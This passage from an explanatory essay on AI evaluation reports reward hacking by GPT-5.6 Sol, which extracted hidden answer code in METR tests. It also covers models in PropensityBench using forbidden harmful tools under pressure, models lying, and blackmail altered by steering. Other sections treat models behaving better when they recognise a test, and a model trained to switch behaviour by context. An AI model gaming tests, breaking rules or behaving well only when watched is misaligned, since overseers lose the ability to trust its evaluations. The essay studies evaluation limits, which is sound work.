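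Taylor and colleagues advise caution about this good result, because models that underperform until given a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for reasons of their own. The study also can't give a general detection rate, because it included few models and only one blue team.

### Contamination

In the same study, training on one example of noughts and crosses brought most models close to a perfect score. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the example. A near-perfect score after this training was therefore poor evidence that the model could play the game.

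Something similar happens by accident when a benchmark's questions and answers are in a model's training data. Researchers call this *contamination*. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had memorised most of a dataset of cause-and-effect pairs used to test causal reasoning.

Contamination weakens the evidence from success in the way that poor elicitation weakens the evidence from failure. Let *f* be the probability that an agent without the capability passes the test anyway. If the engineer again starts from even odds, the probability that an agent which passes has the capability is

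*e* / (*e* + *f*).

With *e* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01, this is 99%. If *f* is 0.5 because the answers may have been in the training data, it falls to 64%.

A model can also pass a test by using a shortcut. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others, largely by using simple rules such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples on which these rules gave the wrong answer, BERT scored lower.

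The best protection against memorized answers is to use new tasks. Testers can also alter old tasks, or give the model part of a known answer and see whether it supplies the rest from memory. None of these checks is conclusive, because developers often keep their training data private and it is unclear how much a question must be reworded to count as new.

Memorised answers may be good enough for some jobs. If Kevin had memorised every vase that would ever come up for sale, an auctioneer could safely employ him. The payment company can't rely on memorised answers, because it will face faults that nobody has seen before.

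### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. A system has to explore each game, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. The score compares the number of actions the system needs with the number people need, so it is not simply the percentage of games won.

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). A harness is the software around a model in a test. The Standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work.

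The two runs also used different amounts of reasoning, but this does not explain the gap. At the highest reasoning setting in both harnesses, Astra scored 62.7% in one and 98.6% in the other. Even with the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

The 99.9% result supports the claim that Astra can learn games of this kind about as efficiently as people do. At the highest reasoning setting in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize tested Astra on its Semi-Private games, which it keeps separate from the public ones, so memorised solutions are a less likely explanation for the result.

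The 62.7% score supports a narrower claim about how well Astra plays when it can rely only on its own notes. It doesn't contradict the higher score, just as a person who does poorly without a notebook may still do better with one.

The lower figure, 62.7%, is more useful for comparing models, because ARC Prize runs every developer's models in the Standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% in that harness, so its score should be compared with Astra's 62.7% rather than the 99.9% that news outlets widely used.

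Sol's low score was partly an elicitation failure. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and, in long games, dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

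Harding and Sharadin would compare models under the conditions that suit each one best, since identical conditions can hold one model back more than another. That seems right for comparing capabilities, but it is fair only if testers put similar effort into finding good conditions for each model. A shared harness avoids this problem, but its results depend partly on how well it suits each model.

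Neither of Astra's scores shows that it can learn everything a person can. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating.

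METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

| How METR treats a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | Capability claim the figure bears on |
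|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) | How long a task Sol completes by permitted means, when it is also free to cheat |
| Discarded | 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours) | How long a task Sol would complete if it attempted the task as intended |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | How long a task Sol can get a passing result on by any means |

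On Harding and Sharadin's definition, when a model copies a hidden answer, its output is directed at something other than the task, so the tester should discard the attempt rather than count it as a failure. The 71-hour figure therefore comes closest to measuring Sol's skill at software tasks. But discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so the interval runs from 13 hours to more than a year of continuous work. The figure may also be too high. If Sol cheated mainly on tasks it could not otherwise solve, METR would have discarded attempts that would have been failures.

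The 11.3-hour figure may instead understate Sol's ability, since Sol may have cheated on some tasks it could have completed properly. It is more useful to a customer who would reject any work obtained by cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the figure roughly level with that of Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6.

The figure of over 270 hours partly reflects a real skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in a test. That skill could matter a great deal to a head of security, but the figure is not evidence that Sol can do nearly seven weeks of software work. The figure is also far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

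METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that Sol's software and research capabilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

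## What it means for a system's dispositions to be safe, and how that is tested

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, because fragility is a matter of what the glass would do if somebody did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simplest definition of this kind, which in slightly different words is:

*An object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred.*

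For the payment agent, M might be copying card numbers, and C might be having access to them while nobody reads the logs. An agent that would copy them in C has the disposition even if the company never gives it access.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young understand safety broadly, as a tendency not to cause or risk harm, especially severe harm. A safety assessment may check for *corrigibility*, the extent to which a system accepts or helps with correction. A corrigible agent might start with a bad habit, but it would not resist when engineers retrained it or shut it down.

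### Finks, masks and mimics

The simple definition suggests testing for a disposition by bringing about C and seeing whether M follows. Philosophers have found three ways this test can go wrong.

A live wire is disposed to conduct electricity when a person touches it. Suppose a very fast circuit-breaker cuts the power as soon as anyone does. The wire is live now, but touching it won't electrocute anyone, because the touch removes the disposition. A *fink* is anything that changes a disposition at the moment of the test. It can also make a dead wire live whenever someone touches it. C. B. Martin invented the original example, with a device he called an electro-fink, and the circuit-breaker version comes from *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997).

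Something similar could happen to the payment company. Its test software might show a confidentiality warning whenever the agent opens the file of card numbers, and the warning might be what stops the agent from copying them. The agent would then pass every test but might copy the numbers on a system without the warning.

A *mask* leaves a disposition in place but blocks its effect. In Mark Johnston's example, a fragile glass is wrapped in packing material, so it would not break if someone struck it. Alexander Bird calls a mask an "antidote", because a poison is still poisonous when the person who swallows it has taken the antidote. A firewall could mask the payment agent's disposition to send out card numbers. An auditor who counts the card numbers that leave the network will then find none, however often the agent tries to send them, so she should count the attempts instead.

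A *mimic* produces the effect of a disposition that the object doesn't have. Lewis imagines a Hater of Styrofoam who tears apart a styrofoam dish whenever he hears the sound it makes when struck. The dish would break if someone struck it, but it isn't fragile. At the payment company, a badly configured backup program might send the agent's working files to an outside server. Card numbers would then leak whenever the agent did its job, although the agent had no tendency to leak them.

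### The model or the whole system

Some philosophers think the simple definition survives these examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that the packed glass has a disposition to break when struck *without its packing*, but not the separate disposition to break when struck.

Lewis objects to this kind of reply in the case of finks. He imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a glass and plans to cast a protective spell the instant anyone strikes it. The glass is physically identical to others from the same production line, which are fragile, so Lewis concludes that it is fragile too, and that dispositions depend only on what a thing is like in itself (and perhaps on the laws of nature).

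Copies of an AI model are identical. Suppose one copy runs inside the company's locked-down network and another runs on a computer with no controls. Lewis's reasoning implies that they have the same dispositions, while Choi and Gundersen's implies that the first may not be disposed to leak card numbers even if the second is. The company doesn't need to settle this, because it controls its own network and needs to know only how the agent behaves there. A developer that lets anyone download the model needs a claim about the model itself, and a good record inside one company's network does little to support it.

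Lewis also repairs the definition. Roughly, a thing has a disposition if it has some internal property that would combine with the stimulus to cause the response, provided the property lasted long enough. He calls this property the *causal basis*. For a glass, it is something about the structure of the material. Someone who understood that structure could tell that the glass was fragile without striking it, and researchers would like to examine AI models in the same way.

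### What a model says it would do

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young divide safety assessments into four kinds, according to what they measure and where the evidence comes from. Here is an example of each for the payment agent:

| | Evidence from behaviour | Evidence from internals |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Give the agent faults to repair and count its successes | Look inside the model for the knowledge and procedures that a repair needs |
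| **Propensity** | Give the agent chances to misuse its access and count how often it does | Look inside the model for processes that would lead it to misuse its access |

The easiest way to assess a propensity is to ask the model about it. Researchers describe a situation, usually offer a few possible actions, and score the model's choice. In the TrustLLM benchmark, for example, the model plays a babysitter who can keep a child safe and entertained or expose the child to something potentially lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that answers to such questionnaires are weak evidence of how an agent built on the same model would behave.

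They illustrate this with a model that works inside an AI company. In a questionnaire, the model might read that a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then have to answer whether it would. An agent in that position would receive a mix of lunch messages, a fire-safety policy, a cheerful email about the new version and a folder of deployment files. Nobody would tell it that the email mattered or list copying itself as an option. The agent would have to work out both and then act over many steps, using tools, stored notes and feedback from its surroundings.

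Models' answers can also change when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. If a model gives opposite answers to two descriptions of the same situation, at least one answer is a false prediction of its behaviour.

The paper's best evidence comes from experiments where models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried out the same requests as agents. In another experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Some of the other evidence is less relevant, such as software that raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. This shows that an agent can do things the bare model can't, but not that its propensities are different.

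Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and regard it as an open question whether an agent's questionnaire answers match its conduct. A company could settle this for its own agent by comparing the agent's answers with its conduct in a realistic simulation, but it would then have little need for the questionnaire because it could observe the conduct directly.

### What a clean record shows

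Suppose the company watches the agent work and never sees it misbehave. If the agent misbehaves at a rate *p*, the chance that it stays clean through 3,000 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.001.

The company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, because at any higher rate it would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. As a rule of thumb, the limit after *n* trials without a failure is 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million such trials.

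The trials also have to be independent. If testers run each of 30 scenarios 100 times, and the agent behaves much the same way in every run of a scenario, they learn little more than they would from 30 trials. The limit is then nearer 10% than 0.1%.

A trial also counts only if the agent had a chance to misbehave. The agent's 200 approved repairs would put an upper limit of about 1.5% on its rate of misbehavior if it had such a chance in each one. But engineers checked every change first, so it may never have had one, in which case the record sets no limit.

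The hardest condition to meet is that the test must resemble real use. Suppose one job in 10,000 gives the agent something to gain from misconduct, and the agent misbehaves every time. A test of 3,000 ordinary jobs has a 74% chance of including no such job, so the agent will probably pass. It would then misbehave about 100 times in a million jobs.

Testers can do much better by creating the temptations themselves. If the agent passes 3,000 tempting jobs, its rate of misconduct on jobs like these is probably below 0.1%. A million real jobs would include about 100 such jobs, so the company should expect at most 0.1 failures on them. This improvement depends on the agent responding to an invented temptation as it would to a real one.

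### PropensityBench

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested how twelve language models respond to temptations of this kind. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biological security, chemical security and "self-proliferation", which includes an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources. The researchers ran each scenario under each of six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tasks.

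In each scenario, the model works as an agent with a job to finish and two tools that could finish it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid using the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. Because the tools are simulated, a model doesn't need any dangerous skill to choose the harmful one, so the test measures the model's dispositions separately from its capabilities.

The safe tool always fails. Each time the agent uses it correctly, it gets an error message explaining that the fault is in the system behind the tool, not in the request. The agent can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. It then receives up to twelve messages that apply increasing pressure. The deadline may shrink from more than six months to less than an hour, and the messages may come from automated systems at first and from senior executives later. Other messages threaten the agent with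 replacement, offer it more authority, or tell it that almost nobody is checking its actions.

A model's score is the percentage of scenarios in which it uses the harmful tool at any point. The researchers also repeated the full-pressure test with a harmless-sounding name for the harmful tool. For example, they renamed `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access` to `enable_direct_log_access_mode`. The tool did the same thing, and the instructions still warned against it.

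| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Without pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 used the harmful tool in 3.6% of scenarios and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 3.7%. Under pressure, the rates rose to 12.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 77.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A company that tested only without pressure would have had no safety reason to prefer either model.

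For o4-mini, the name of the tool mattered more than the pressure. Its score rose from 7.8% to 15.8% under pressure, and to 59.3% when the harmful tool also had a harmless-sounding name. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that many models rely more on alarming words than on the consequences of an action. This is a serious weakness, because a real tool that could do damage will often have an ordinary name.

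Part of the increase under pressure may come from repetition, because the no-pressure score covers only the opening round, while the full-pressure score counts a harmful choice in any of thirteen rounds. If every round carried the same risk as the opening one, o3's score could rise from 2.2% to as much as 25%, so repetition alone could explain its actual score of 10.5%. Under the same assumption, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score could rise to at most 39%, but it reached 77.8%, so something in the later rounds, either the messages or the accumulating errors, must have made this model more likely to use the harmful tool.

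The researchers also asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, and in more than 99% of cases the models answered that they were not. This shows that a model can state a rule correctly and then break it. It doesn't quite show that models mispredict their own behaviour, because the question was about the rules, not about what the models would do.

Sehwag and colleagues found almost no relationship between these scores and the models' general ability, with a correlation of about 0.10. They measured ability by the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The paper doesn't make clear whether the more capable models were slightly safer or slightly less safe, because the text and a figure caption describe the correlation differently. With only twelve models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a fairly strong relationship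 in either direction remains possible. The result is still evidence against assuming that more capable models are automatically safer.

The scenarios are also harsher than most real work. An employee whose approved tool kept failing would normally ask a colleague for help, but in these scenarios the only way to finish the job is to break the rules. The scores therefore measure how models behave in this kind of situation and are not estimates of how often they misbehave in ordinary use.

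All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and rates like these can change quickly between versions. For example, in Apollo Research's test with an impossible task, GPT-5.5 lied roughly four times as often as GPT-5.4. Testers therefore have to measure propensities again for every new model.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave well because something in its input suggests that it is being tested. If it would misuse its access only when it saw no such sign, an obvious test would never create the conditions for misuse. The model would still have the disposition throughout the test, with no fink or mask involved.

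Models can often recognise tests. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) cites earlier studies, including one by Apollo Research, in which leading models could tell from a transcript whether it came from a test, and could distinguish tests of ability from tests of safety. This matters for safety testing only if it changes what a model does.

Zhuang and Aranguri looked for such a change in Qwen3-32B, a model whose internals researchers can examine. They gave it 55 harmful requests, such as one for instructions on making explosives, 500 times each. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare runs in which it mentioned being tested with those in which it didn't.

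The model refused 34.7% of the time when its output didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it wrote that someone was testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it wrote that someone was testing its safety, for example by checking whether it would follow its guidelines. Over all runs, the refusal rate was 44.7%. If the model never suspected a test when it received the same requests in real use, its refusal rate might be closer to 34.7%, and the test would have made it look about ten percentage points safer than it was.

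These figures show a correlation, which might arise because more blatantly dangerous requests produce both more talk of testing and more refusals. This probably explains some of the gap but not all of it, because a large gap remains when every request counts equally, with average refusal rates of 38.8% and 73.6%. The researchers also chose the 55 requests that produced the most talk of testing, so the effect on a typical safety test could be much smaller.

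There is some evidence of a causal effect in another model, Kimi K2.5. Zhuang and Aranguri describe an experiment in which Aranguri and Bloom (2026) had the model continue its reasoning from just before and just after the sentence that mentioned a test. Aranguri and Bloom reported that the sentence itself changed how often the model complied. The same method was inconclusive for Qwen3-32B, because in 66% of the continuations from before the sentence, the model soon mentioned a test anyway.

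All of these studies rely on what models write, so they would count a model as unaware if it detected signs of a test but didn't mention them.

Barnett and Thiergart had already raised this problem in 2024 when discussing *honeypots*, situations where a system could apparently do harm unnoticed. They argue that misbehaviour in a honeypot can reveal misalignment, but that good behaviour is never robust evidence of alignment, because a sophisticated system might recognise the trap. "Never" seems too strong for a system too weak to tell a trap from a real opportunity. For such a system, a long record of good behaviour in varied honeypots would be good evidence about similar situations. But the argument gets stronger as models become better at recognising tests. Whether any behavioural test could avoid this problem is partly a mathematical question.

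### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can make it less likely to treat its situation as a test. They record its internal activity when its instructions suggest a test and when they suggest real use, then calculate the average difference. Adding or subtracting this difference while the model runs can raise or lower that likelihood, a method called *steering*. According to Zhuang and Aranguri, Anthropic has used such methods in safety tests of its Claude models.

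Steering may not remove the suspicion that matters, which is that the model's safety is being tested. When Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen3-32B away from talk of testing, some runs still mentioned a test. Among these, the share that referred only to a safety test fell from 43.9% to 37.7%, a change within the margin of error, while vague mentions of a test rose from 18.5% to 41.9%. A developer could therefore report a large drop in evaluation awareness even though the remaining mentions were about as likely as before to refer only to a safety test.

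Steering a model to suppress talk of testing can also have other effects. Zhuang and Aranguri cite one study in which the steering direction overlapped with the model's representation of the user's intent, and another in which unrelated directions worked as well as the intended one. If a steered model behaves worse, the cause may be reduced awareness of testing or a changed representation of the user's intent.

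Researchers have also found internal states that affect misconduct directly. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) describes experiments in which Sofroniew and colleagues altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of emotions. This changed how often the model engaged in blackmail, flattery and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). In Lewis's terms, these representations may be part of the causal basis of the misconduct. But knowing that a state influences blackmail is not enough to establish, by inspecting a model, that it would never blackmail anyone.

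To test how well internal methods detect a hidden disposition, researchers need models whose dispositions they already know. They can plant a disposition in a model and ask a separate team of auditors to find it, as Taylor and colleagues did with sandbagging. In that study, the auditors' internal probes were unreliable, and the decisive evidence was behavioural: one model's scores jumped after further training.

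Those auditors also knew what kind of misconduct they were looking for. The payment company's head of security does not, and an ordinary model may have a harmful tendency that nobody planted or has thought to look for.

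## Whether behaviour can reveal a disposition

Suppose the payment company could test its agent as many times as it liked. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, argues that no finite amount of such evidence can distinguish an aligned model from one that behaves well only when it detects a test. Santos-Grueiro presented this argument as a theorem in an earlier preprint. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, goes further and claims that no procedure can quickly and correctly sort all AI systems into aligned and misaligned. All three papers are recent preprints, so other researchers have had little time to check them.

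### Dispositions that a test cannot tell apart

An *evaluation regime* is the setup in which testers observe a model, including the tasks, instructions, tools and scoring. *Evaluation awareness* here means that the model's behaviour depends on a cue that accompanies testing. The model needn't understand the cue, so a habit that depends on the format of test questions would count. The *indistinguishability set* contains every disposition that would produce the same observable behaviour, with the same probabilities, in a given regime.

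The theorem has three premises:

1. Testers observe the model in only a finite set of situations, *H*.
2. The model's behaviour can depend on a cue *z* that is correlated with being in a test.
3. Two dispositions, θ and θ′, produce the same behaviour throughout *H* but different behaviour somewhere outside it.

The conclusion is that no test limited to *H* can show which of the two dispositions the model has. In symbols, let π_θ(*a* | *h*, *z*) be the probability that a model with disposition θ takes action *a* in situation *h* when it receives cue *z*. If

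π_θ(*a* | *h*, *z*) = π_θ′(*a* | *h*, *z*) for every *h* in *H* and every *z* that occurs in the test,

then every possible test record *D* is equally likely under both dispositions:

P_θ(*D*) = P_θ′(*D*).

The theorem holds because the probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and each step has the same probability under θ as under θ′. The third premise already assumes most of the conclusion, so the theorem is hard to dispute, but it does not establish how likely a real model is to have the bad disposition.

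For example, suppose every order in the company's tests has a number that begins with TEST. The agent might have one of three dispositions. *Honest* never copies card numbers. *Careless* copies them on 1% of jobs, in tests and in real use. *Selective* copies them whenever it can, unless the order number begins with TEST. If the head of security starts by thinking these equally likely, Bayes' rule gives her the following probabilities after a clean record:

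| Disposition | Before testing | After 500 clean test jobs | After 5,000 clean test jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 33.3% | 49.8% | 50% |
| Careless | 33.3% | 0.3% | Almost 0 |
| Selective | 33.3% | 49.8% | 50% |

The first 500 jobs nearly rule out Careless, which had only a 0.7% chance of producing 500 clean jobs. But more jobs of the same kind cannot separate Honest from Selective, because both are certain to pass every one. She would learn more by using realistic order numbers. If the agent still copies nothing, she can rule out Selective too. However, a different agent might recognise test orders by their round prices, and she would have to anticipate that as well.

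The earlier preprint illustrates the theorem with a simulation in which an agent crosses a grid containing lava. Guardrails are always visible in the tests but appear only half the time elsewhere. One agent avoids the lava everywhere, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. Outside the test conditions, the failure rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

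A similar theorem applies to bridges. No finite set of load tests logically excludes a bridge that holds during every test and collapses on some other day. Engineers ignore this possibility because they know of nothing in steel or concrete that would cause it. In a language model, training could cause the equivalent. Developers reward good behaviour on training tasks that may resemble tests, so a model could learn to behave well only on tasks of that kind, and models can often recognise tests. This makes Selective a more reasonable worry than such a bridge, but the theorem doesn't give its probability. The preprint doesn't claim that good behaviour in tests implies deception.

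### How realistic a test would have to be

Selective can behave differently in real use only because it can see a difference. The preprint turns this into a bound:

*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

Here *V* is the largest amount by which the probability of any kind of action, such as copying card numbers, differs between tests and real use. *I* is how much information, in nats, everything the model observes gives about whether it is in a test. If *I* is zero, the model must behave the same way in tests and in real use.

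A standard result in statistics gives a version that is easier to apply. Suppose half of the agent's jobs are tests, and the best possible judge, who sees everything the agent sees, can tell which jobs are tests with accuracy *q*. The agent's rate of misconduct can then differ between tests and real use by at most 2*q* − 1. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the difference could be as large as 80 percentage points. The company could guarantee a difference of no more than one point only if the judge were right at most 50.5% of the time.

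Such tests would have to look almost exactly like ordinary work. Testers then couldn't fill them with temptations, because ordinary work seldom offers any.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly testers can go wrong when dangerous inputs are rare in tests but common in real use. One example is a self-driving car whose tests include very little snow, sold to someone in a snowy region. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on trigger inputs. Let ε be the share of test inputs that are triggers, δ the share of real inputs that are, *L* the extra harm on each trigger and *m* the number of tests. Whatever method testers use to estimate the average harm in real use, their average error for at least one of the two models is at least

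(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*.

Suppose triggers make up one in 10,000 test inputs but half of real inputs, and the unsafe model always causes harm on them (*L* = 1). After 1,000 tests, the bound is about 0.11, so any estimate of the rate of harm will be wrong by at least 11 percentage points on average for one of the models.

This bound assumes that testers draw inputs at random. A tester who thinks of snow can test the car in snow. But Srivastava also shows that choosing questions based on earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case, where triggers are scattered at random among all possible inputs and each new question has the same small chance of finding one. How much a tester can improve on random sampling therefore depends on whether a person might guess the trigger.

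### An experiment with a model trained to switch

The earlier preprint reports an experiment to show that a language model could have a disposition like Selective's. The researcher used Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that anyone can download, and trained it to give the label "refuse" when its instructions stated that it was being evaluated and "comply" when they stated that it was in real use. Both labels were harmless, and the model wrote no dangerous content.

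On requests outside its training data, the model gave the intended label every time under both instructions. Someone who used only the evaluation instruction would have seen the same outputs as from a model that always refuses.

The researcher then reworded the instructions while keeping their meaning, in 2,880 cases:

| Meaning of the instructions | "Refuse" | "Comply" | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
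| An evaluation is under way | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| The model is in real use | 501 | 1 | 938 |

The model gave the intended label in only 459 cases, or 15.9%, down from 100%. The counts don't support the preprint's interpretation that the model chose a different policy in about 84% of cases. Most of the failures were answers with no valid label, and the model never answered "comply" when the instructions described an evaluation. When it gave a valid label, the label was "refuse" in 959 of 960 cases, whatever the instructions meant. The model had apparently learned to react to particular wording rather than to the idea of a test. A tester who varied the wording would soon have noticed the odd behaviour.

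The experiment still shows that such a model can exist, which is enough for the theorem. The preprint also uses it to answer the objection that training tends to favour simpler dispositions, without a hidden switch. That answer is less convincing because the researcher rewarded the switch directly, so the result is little evidence of how often a model would acquire one when nobody intended it. Differences in the behaviour of ordinary models, such as Qwen3-32B's higher refusal rate when it mentioned a safety test, are more relevant to that question.

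### Soundness, completeness and tractability

Agarwal defines a verifier as any procedure that takes an AI system as input and returns "aligned" or "unaligned", so the claim isn't limited to behavioural tests. A verifier is *sound* if it never passes a misaligned system, and *complete* if it passes every aligned one. It is *tractable* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. According to Agarwal, no verifier can have all three properties.

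A verifier can easily achieve two of soundness, completeness and speed. One that passes every system is complete and fast but unsound, and one that rejects every system is sound and fast but incomplete. Existing solvers are sound and complete for some kinds of network and requirement, but they can take exponentially long.

Agarwal supports the claim with two theorems, which the paper calls the semantic barrier and the statistical barrier.

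### Rice's theorem and the semantic barrier

The semantic barrier relies partly on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it ever copies card numbers. Suppose one could. Take any program P and write a new program Q, which first runs P in isolation, so that P cannot reach the card file, and then copies the card numbers. Q copies them if and only if P halts, so the checker's result for Q would show whether P halts. But no procedure can determine this for every program.

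Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI and conclude that no method can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. But, as with halting, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, and people can still prove things about a particular one. Melo and colleagues accept this, and argue that developers should build AI systems from operations already proved aligned instead of checking finished models.

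That proposal has its own difficulty, because operations that are safe separately may be harmful in combination. An agent may have good reason to read the card file and to send emails, but doing one after the other could leak every card number. A developer would also have to prove that the combinations are safe.

Agarwal concedes that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly cover today's language models, because they read a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision. Such a model has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle someone could check them all. In practice there are far too many to check, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

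For such models, Agarwal relies instead on a result about ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. Checking whether the output of such a network stays within given limits for every input in a region is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Agarwal extends the result to any non-trivial alignment property. This claim is too strong, because whether a network gives a positive output for one particular input is a non-trivial property, and running the network once settles it.

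A problem that is hard in general can be easy for a particular network. Agarwal trained a small network with two inputs and 32 internal units, and wanted to certify that its output was at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. Agarwal used interval bound propagation, a fast, sound method that calculates the range of values each unit could take and passes these ranges from layer to layer. The ranges are too wide because the method ignores relationships between units. It certified the requirement when checking up to 49% of the region, but gave no verdict when checking 64% or more.

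This result mainly shows the weakness of that method, though Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the trilemma. With two inputs, 32 units of this type divide the plane into at most 529 pieces. On each piece the output is a linear function whose lowest value is at a corner, so a computer could check all the pieces almost instantly. The network was also correct on only 95% of a grid of test points, so it might actually violate the requirement somewhere, and then it would be right not to certify the whole region. But the number of pieces grows extremely fast in larger networks, which is why nobody can check them all for a modern language model.

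### A system with one parameter

The statistical barrier is the claim that a fast verifier can test a system on only finitely many inputs, so a sound verifier must reject some aligned systems. Agarwal illustrates it with a system that has a single parameter, θ. The system takes a number *x* between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if *x* is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05.

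A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned because it outputs 1 on 96% of inputs, while one with θ = 0.06 is misaligned because it outputs 1 on only 94%. Their outputs differ only when *x* is between 0.04 and 0.06. If a verifier tests only the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, both systems output 1 every time, so the verifier must give them the same verdict. It is unsound if it passes both and incomplete if it rejects both.

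But the verifier could have asked about 0.05, where the aligned system outputs 1 and the misaligned one outputs 0. The cut-off is part of the definition of alignment, so a tester would know to ask there. The answer to this one question correctly classifies every system in the family except the one whose θ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal also proves that after *n* questions, a sound verifier wrongly rejects a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) wide. In that proof, Agarwal chooses the cut-off after the verifier has fixed its questions, so the result doesn't apply to a tester who knows the cut-off beforehand.

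This reply has limited force for a large language model, because nobody knows which question would reveal misalignment. A different objection applies to systems of any size. Under Agarwal's definition, the verifier receives the system itself, so it can read the parameter and compare it with 0.05. In this example, that comparison is sound, complete and fast. The proof of the statistical barrier works only for a verifier that judges the system solely by its answers to questions.

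A verifier that examines the system can cover infinitely many inputs with a finite amount of work. Agarwal's introduction gives the example of a sorting algorithm that people can prove correct for every possible list.

The trilemma still holds despite this objection. If checking every system in some class is NP-hard, and NP-hard problems have no efficient solution, as is widely believed, then no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable for that class. The semantic barrier alone establishes this. But the objection refutes Agarwal's further claim that a separate statistical barrier would remain even if computation were no obstacle.

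### Alignment defined by inputs and outputs

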